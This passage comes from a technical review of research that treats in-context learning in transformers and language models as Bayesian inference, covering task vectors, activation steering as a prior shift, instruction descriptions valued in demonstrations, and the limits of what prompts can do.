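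Averaging such hidden states would not produce a meaningful task vector. The network's predictions were still nearly optimal, so the absence of a task vector is not evidence that a network's predictions depart from Bayes' rule. The method worked for Markov chains in which the next symbol depended on the previous ten, so it seems to fail only when the relevant history has no fixed length.

### The same measurements in pretrained models

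The researchers then examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They took 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues and paired each with an unusual variant, such as giving the first letter of the input or spelling the answer backwards. In 11 models, the space spanned by the 12 task vectors explained 51% to 67% of the variation in hidden states for the normal tasks at the best layer, but at most 12% for the variants. In the other model, Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 70% and 41%. The measure is not informative for that model, because its hidden states for ordinary prose overlapped with the space almost as much as its hidden states for the variants did.

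Among five candidate tasks, the one with the largest weight was the right one about as often as chance after one demonstration and at least 97% of the time after four. A posterior behaves this way when evidence accumulates quickly. But the readout could identify the task even when the model performed it poorly. After 20 demonstrations, the readout was perfect for Llama 3 8B, although the model's median accuracy on the tasks was only 8%, measured by the first token of the answer.

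The low overlap for the variants is also weaker evidence than in the small networks. It doesn't show that the models handled the variants by a different process, because a familiar task that was not among the 12, such as naming a country's currency, could also lie mostly outside the space of those 12. The researchers did not intervene on these models' hidden states either, so the evidence is only correlational.

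### Examples as evidence and steering as a change of prior

*Activation steering* means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to push its behavior in some direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that steering changes the prior while examples supply evidence. For a model that may or may not adopt a persona, the combined effect is

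log odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The other symbols are constants fitted to the model's behavior.

Suppose b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the odds become even when the square root of N is 6, which takes 36 examples. Steering with a strength of 1 reduces this to 16 examples, and a strength of −1 raises it to 64. Near even odds, a small change in the steering or the number of examples can switch the model's behavior.

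The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas that the model normally rejects, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The prompts contained up to 128 questions, each answered "yes" or "no" in character. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become dominant, with a correlation of 0.97.

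The close fit confirms that the two effects add in log odds, but it supports the Bayesian interpretation less directly. For independent examples of equal strength, Bayes' rule requires α = 0, so that four times as many examples provide four times the evidence. In the case above, they provide only twice the evidence. The researchers added this discount to match learning curves that others had observed. Describing steering as a change to the "prior" is also partly a choice of wording, because a fixed amount of extra evidence would add the same constant. The researchers fitted the formula to average behavior, and it failed when the steering was very strong. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

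*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* looks for the same beliefs in the hidden states. Its prompts listed first-person statements by one of three personas. For the psychopathic persona, the weight on the correct task vector rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.50 after 4, 0.73 after 64 and 0.95 after 128. In the question-and-answer format, the correlation between the weights and the log odds of the model's answers was 0.92.

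But when 32 statements came from two personas, the weight on each persona was nearly proportional to its share of the statements. A Bayesian predictor that assumed a single author would not produce proportional weights. If each statement doubled the odds for its own persona, 24 statements against 8 would give odds of 65,536 to 1, not 3 to 1. Averaging one vector per statement would produce proportional weights, and so would a Bayesian predictor that expected mixed authorship. The weights in this language model resemble a posterior only loosely, unlike those in the small networks.

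### Following a model's beliefs through a story

Stories provide less regular evidence than lists of examples, and a later sentence can reverse the effect of an earlier one. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped there, and both changes reversed when he rescued them.

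A linear formula predicted these ratings from the model's hidden states with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hidden states came from runs that contained only the story, so they contained this information before anyone asked the model about it. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances.

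Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering towards one emotion generally affected similar emotions more than dissimilar ones, although the correlation was moderate (0.65). This suggests that the hypotheses in a language model are points in a space, where changing one also affects its neighbors, whereas most of the theory treats them as separate entries in a list. Bigelow and colleagues tested only six emotions, which they chose in advance, so there were only 15 distances between pairs to compare.

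They describe the path of the ratings as a series of changing beliefs, but a rating is not a posterior probability. A rating of 5 out of 10 for happiness could mean that the model assigns all its probability to the story being moderately happy, or that it splits its probability between very happy and very sad. They also had no ideal predictor to compare the model with, since nobody knows how much a given sentence should change these ratings. The experiment therefore shows that the model keeps an organized, continually updated summary of the story, but not that it updates the summary by Bayes' rule.

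## How written instructions narrow the hypotheses, compared with examples

Most prompts describe a task, with or without demonstrations. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* treats a description as a change to the prior over tasks and examines how many demonstrations would improve predictions by the same amount.

### A description as a prior

The theory gives every description two properties. *Specificity* is how little uncertainty the description leaves about the task, provided it concerns the right one. "Write this report as an accountant" leaves most of the task open, while a step-by-step workflow leaves little. *Reliability* is the probability p that the description concerns the right task at all, since an instruction can be out of date or meant for something else. After reading the description, an ideal predictor has the prior

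P(task | description) = p × P_desc(task) + (1 − p) × P₀(task)

where P_desc is the prior that a relevant description implies, and P₀ is the prior without any description.

The paper analyzes this for linear regression with d coefficients, random inputs and noise of variance 1. Without a description, each coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and, in the examples below, variance 10. A description supplies a guess for every coefficient. If the description is relevant, the true coefficients vary around these guesses with variance 1/c, so the precision c measures how specific the description is.

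### The value of a description in demonstrations

The value of a description is the number of extra demonstrations that the same predictor would need, without the description, to reach the same error. For a fully reliable description, the calculation is short. Before any demonstrations, the expected squared error is 1/c for each coefficient, or d/c in total. A predictor with t demonstrations, no description and almost no prior knowledge has an expected error of d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

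t = c + d + 1

With d = 5 and c = 100, the description leaves an error of 5/100, or 0.05. It takes 106 demonstrations to reach the same error, since 5/(106 − 6) is also 0.05. The extra d + 1 = 6 demonstrations are needed because random inputs leave some combinations of coefficients less certain than others. If every demonstration were equally informative about all the coefficients, 100 would be enough.

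A small chance that the description is irrelevant removes most of this value. Suppose p is 0.9 and the guesses are otherwise almost exact. The ideal predictor multiplies each guess by 0.9, and the expected squared error of each coefficient is

0.9 × (0.1² × 10) + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9² × 10) = 0.09 + 1.81 = 1.90

Shrinking correct guesses by a tenth contributes 0.09 to the error, and using guesses that belong to another task contributes 1.81. About 95% of the error therefore comes from the one case in ten where the description is irrelevant, and more precise guesses can't reduce that part.

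In general, an unreliable description can't reduce the error below (1 − p²) × 10 per coefficient. When t is smaller than d, t demonstrations leave d − t directions undetermined, with an error of about 10 each. This total matches the description's minimum error when t = p²d. An unreliable description is therefore worth at most about p²d demonstrations, here 4.05. That figure assumes a very vague prior, and with a variance of 10 the maximum is 4.7. Raising c from 1 to 100 increases the value of a reliable description from 5.9 to 106 demonstrations, but that of the unreliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

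Demonstrations can then restore much of the lost value, because they provide evidence about whether the description is relevant:

| Description of a task with five coefficients | Value before any demonstrations | Value after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Specific (c = 100), certainly relevant | 106 | 103 |
| Specific (c = 100), relevant with probability 0.9 | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Vague (c = 0.52), certainly relevant | 4.7 | 0.45 |
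| Specific (c = 100), certainly relevant, but covers only three coefficients | 3.2 | 44.0 |

At first, the specific but unreliable description and the vague one have the same value. After a hundred demonstrations, the vague one is almost worthless because the demonstrations provide far more information. They usually confirm the specific one, so its precise guesses then get almost full weight. The specific description's value stays near 5 until there are as many demonstrations as coefficients, then climbs to 18.5 by the eighth demonstration. A partial description gains value with more demonstrations because the two coefficients it leaves out dominate the error until the demonstrations determine them.

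The exact figures depend on the Gaussian setting, but some ceiling exists whatever the form of the two priors, because the squared error without demonstrations is always at least 1 − p times the error without a description.

### Trained transformers

To test whether networks can learn to use descriptions this way, the researchers trained a separate 12-layer transformer on such prompts for each combination of specificity and reliability. The prompts contained the guesses but not their specificity or reliability, which the networks had to learn from the training data. The networks fell furthest short of the ideal predictor on reliable descriptions with c = 10, which were worth 14.3 demonstrations to the networks and 16.1 to the ideal predictor. In the other main settings, the difference was at most 0.3 demonstrations.

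The networks kept assuming the reliability they had learned in training, even when it changed at test time. Those trained on 90% reliable descriptions multiplied the guesses by about 0.88 even when every test description was relevant, and so got only 60% of the ideal value. When one test description in ten was irrelevant, networks trained only on relevant descriptions predicted worse with a description than without one if they had six or more demonstrations. Bayes' rule implies the same for a predictor that gives irrelevance a prior of zero. Networks trained at 99% reliability still benefited from the descriptions.

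### Language models with and without reasoning

The test for language models had only one unknown, the mean of a set of normally distributed numbers. A typical prompt gave the standard deviation of the numbers as 60 and added that their mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. It then listed one, two or four numbers and asked for the next. This description is as precise as (60/10)², or 36, numbers, so after n numbers with average ȳ the ideal prediction is

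(36 × 510 + n × ȳ) / (36 + n)

In a second version, the prompt included a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. One in ten descriptions was in fact irrelevant. The table gives the value of the description in numbers, as the median over the three prompt lengths.

| Predictor | Relevant description, without reasoning | Relevant description, with reasoning | 10% chance of being wrong, without reasoning | 10% chance of being wrong, with reasoning |
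|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |

Without reasoning, every model tested made far too little use of the description. Claude Opus 4.6's typical error rose from 13.6 to 18.9 when the prompt contained two numbers instead of one, which suggests it gave the numbers too much weight. With reasoning, four of the six models, including the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B, had almost the same error as the ideal predictor. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly when it had only one number, and gpt-oss-20b, which made arithmetic mistakes.

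A model could have done well by trusting every description, so the researchers also gave the same accurate descriptions with a stated standard deviation of 30. The ideal predictor's value fell to 13.7, and those of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14. These models were therefore using the stated precision.

In the version with the warning, the predictor also has to update the probability that the description is right. Suppose the only number in the prompt is 700. That number is about 22 times as probable if the description is wrong as if it is right, so the probability that the description is right falls from 90% to 29%, and the ideal prediction is about 647. A predictor that kept the probability at 90% would answer 534. Over all the tasks, the description is worth 5.0 numbers to the ideal predictor but would be worth only 0.3 to one that didn't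 update, so nearly all of its value comes from the update.

The models made the update only when the prompt specified what held if the description was wrong. In another test, with a stated reliability of 50%, the researchers measured how closely the weight on the description tracked the posterior probability that it was relevant. A score of 1 means full tracking and 0 means none. When the prompt added only that the mean was otherwise "unknown", the scores were 0.01 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.6. When it gave the range as 100 to 999, all three scores were between 0.96 and 0.99. The word "unknown" doesn't determine the right update, but hardly any reading of it would justify making none. Real instructions seldom come with a stated reliability, let alone an account of what holds if they are wrong, so the good results with explicit warnings may not carry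 over to ordinary prompts.

Informal wording caused a similar problem. When the description used notation like "Mean: 510 ± 10", Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated the stated mean in 91% of the replies in which it had reasoned. This notation leaves it unclear what the second number measures, so the model had less information to calculate with.

A test with notes in plain words gave better results. It used the introduction's 60 message-sorting rules and a specific note that ruled out all but two. When the prompt already held two sorted messages, adding the note helped the ideal predictor as much as 11.4 more sorted messages would have. The equivalent was 9.9 messages for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning. GPT-6 Sol without reasoning scored higher, at 13.5, but this reflects a weakness of the measure. The model learned so slowly from sorted messages that it would have needed many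 to match the note, and its error with the note was still nearly five times the ideal predictor's.

### Listing the hypotheses in the prompt

An instruction can also list the candidate rules. Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, trained small networks on prompts that began with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis was a table that assigned the label 0 or 1 to every possible input. The prompt then gave input-label pairs from one of the listed hypotheses, and the network had to predict the labels and finally name the hypothesis.

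The list should help because it leaves fewer labelings to consider. Six inputs with two possible labels each can be labeled in 2⁶, or 64, ways. If all 64 are equally probable, the labels of three inputs provide no information about the other three. But if the prompt lists eight of the labelings at random, including the correct one, the same three labels leave an average of only 0.8 of the seven wrong ones. In the experiments, a transformer given the list predicted labels with about 95% accuracy after three pairs, compared with about 80% for one without it.

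The transformer could also use lists it had not seen in training. It named the right hypothesis almost every time when the list was a new combination of familiar hypotheses, and 80% to 90% of the time when every hypothesis on the list was new. Increasing the number of training hypotheses from 8 to 32 also raised label accuracy on new hypotheses late in the prompt, from 80% to 99% with a list but only from 80% to 90% without one. LSTMs, which had done well on the GINC corpus, named the right hypothesis no more often than chance.

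These networks literally select a hypothesis from a set that the prompt supplies, so a rule that had no weight of its own after training can become a candidate by being included. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are more explicit than real instructions, which seldom spell out every possibility.

A prompt can also convey a prior without describing it. Zhu and colleagues, for example, gave their transformer a prior by including related datasets in the prompt. A user can change such a prior by replacing the datasets, without retraining the network.

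### Instructions that pretraining never paired with the task

A correct instruction may still mislead a model that has learned to associate it with something else. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but in text about programming "revert" usually means "undo". *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* calls an instruction *unsupported* for a task if it never occurred with that task in pretraining, even if its words are common elsewhere.

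With a single instruction at the start of the prompt, the log odds of the right task A over another task B are

log prior odds − r + sum of the evidence from the demonstrations

where r = log [P(instruction | B) / P(instruction | A)]. If the instruction never occurred with task A but did occur with task B, r is infinite. Taken literally, Bayes' rule then excludes the right task for good, whatever the demonstrations show.

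The paper avoids this by giving r a finite value. It extends the model's scores smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, through the space of word vectors. A fixed instruction then adds a fixed penalty, while the evidence from demonstrations keeps growing. If the instruction favors the wrong task by 10 nats and each demonstration favors the right one by 0.5 nats, the two balance after 20 demonstrations. After 40, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 for the right task, assuming equal priors. Copying the same instruction into every demonstration changes nothing in this analysis, because the copies count as one choice of wording. The error of the extended predictor falls exponentially, as it does without an instruction.

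If every demonstration has a different odd instruction, the evidence for the wrong task also adds up. If each instruction favors the wrong task by 0.3 nats, the net evidence for the right task falls from 0.5 to 0.2 nats per demonstration. At 0.6 nats each, every further demonstration makes the right task less probable. Misleading jumps between examples can do the same in the theory of Xie and colleagues. Typos that differ from one example to the next could also have this effect, as could examples that several people wrote in their own terminology.

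The guarantee for a fixed instruction makes the usual assumptions of such proofs (finitely many distinguishable tasks, and a prior above zero for the right one). It also requires that r is finite and that the real model stays close to the extended predictor. The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption about r, which the pretraining data cannot confirm because they contain no cases from which to estimate r. The theorem therefore describes a model that assigns an unfamiliar instruction a low but nonzero probability. It does not show that language models do so.

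The researchers compared fixed and varying instructions on Qwen3-235B, using one addition problem whose answer was 1,345. The prompts contained 1 to 50 worked sums. With the usual plus sign, the probabilities of the correct digits hardly changed as the researchers added examples. When a multiplication sign replaced every plus sign, the probabilities changed a lot at first and then settled. When each example had a multiplication, division or subtraction sign chosen at random, large jumps continued even with many examples.

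This result fits the theory, but it comes from a single problem, and the experiment measured how much the probabilities changed, not whether the answers were right. Each added example in the last condition also brought a new random sign, which could cause fluctuations even in a model that had recognized addition. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check whether these combinations of sign and sum were absent from pretraining.

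The theory also implies that the more informative the demonstrations are, the fewer it should take to outweigh a misleading instruction. The comparison in the introduction gives an idea of how much informativeness matters, though it involved no misleading instructions. On one task, Qwen3-235B scored 60% with eight identifying demonstrations and 20% with eight ambiguous ones.

### Which behaviors no prompt can produce

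*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) examines when a prompt can make a Bayesian predictor behave ideally on the user's target. Such a prompt exists if the target is a single task with a prior probability above zero, because enough typical data from that task will concentrate the posterior on it.

A prompt made of examples may have to be long to keep the prediction stable. Suppose a predictor starts with a uniform prior over the biases of a coin, and the target coin lands heads 20% of the time. After eight flips with one head, its predicted probability of heads is (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.20. But if the next three flips are heads, the prediction jumps to 5/13, or 0.38. After 998 flips with 199 heads, the prediction is again 0.20, and three more heads barely change it.

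No sequence of flips can prepare this predictor for a mixture of tasks. Suppose that each new sequence will come from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal probability. The ideal predictor for this target has a prior with two peaks. After a prompt with h heads and t tails, the actual predictor's posterior for the bias θ is proportional to

θʰ × (1 − θ)ᵗ

which never has more than one peak. A prompt with five heads and five tails puts the peak at 0.5, between the two coins. If ten further flips then include eight heads, the predictor gives the next head a probability of 14/22, or 0.64, whereas the ideal predictor for the two coins gives 0.80. Without the prompt the prediction would have been 0.75, so the balanced prompt does harm.

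Genewein and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and an LSTM, both trained on coins with random biases. Besides real flips, they tried *soft prompts*, sequences of vectors that gradient descent tunes for the target and that need not match any token. A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict the single 20% coin ideally, which no sequence of six real flips did. No prompt was enough for the mixture of two coins, even with 25 vectors, but training the weights further worked. The theory does not strictly cover soft prompts, since they are unlike anything in the training data. A soft prompt even brought an untrained transformer close to the ideal predictions for the two coins, though only for sequences of about the length used in tuning.

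The model also cannot do tasks that require behavior unlike anything in the pretraining mixture, unless a plan can break them into familiar steps. It can still handle a coin whose bias never occurred in training, because the uniform prior covers that bias.

The limit on mixtures depends on the pretraining distribution too. If the prior contains only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both equally probable. A prompt can also increase uncertainty. Suppose a predictor assigns a 99% probability to a coin being fair and 1% to it always landing tails. After seven tails in a row, the probability that it always lands tails rises to 56%.

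Genewein and colleagues also construct a pretraining distribution in which each text opens with a program that computes the prior for the rest of the text. A prompt can then produce any mixture by specifying it directly. Solomonoff's predictor can also approximate any computable target after a suitable prompt, but the known prompts are very long, and whether short ones exist is an open problem.

They call their constructions artificial, but a written instruction that one of two coins will be used does something similar. Its success depends on whether the model learned in pretraining to treat such statements as information about the data that follow. The transformer trained on lists of hypotheses had learned this, so a list of two rules could give it a prior with two peaks. The coin networks were trained only on flips, which cannot express that one of two particular coins will be used.
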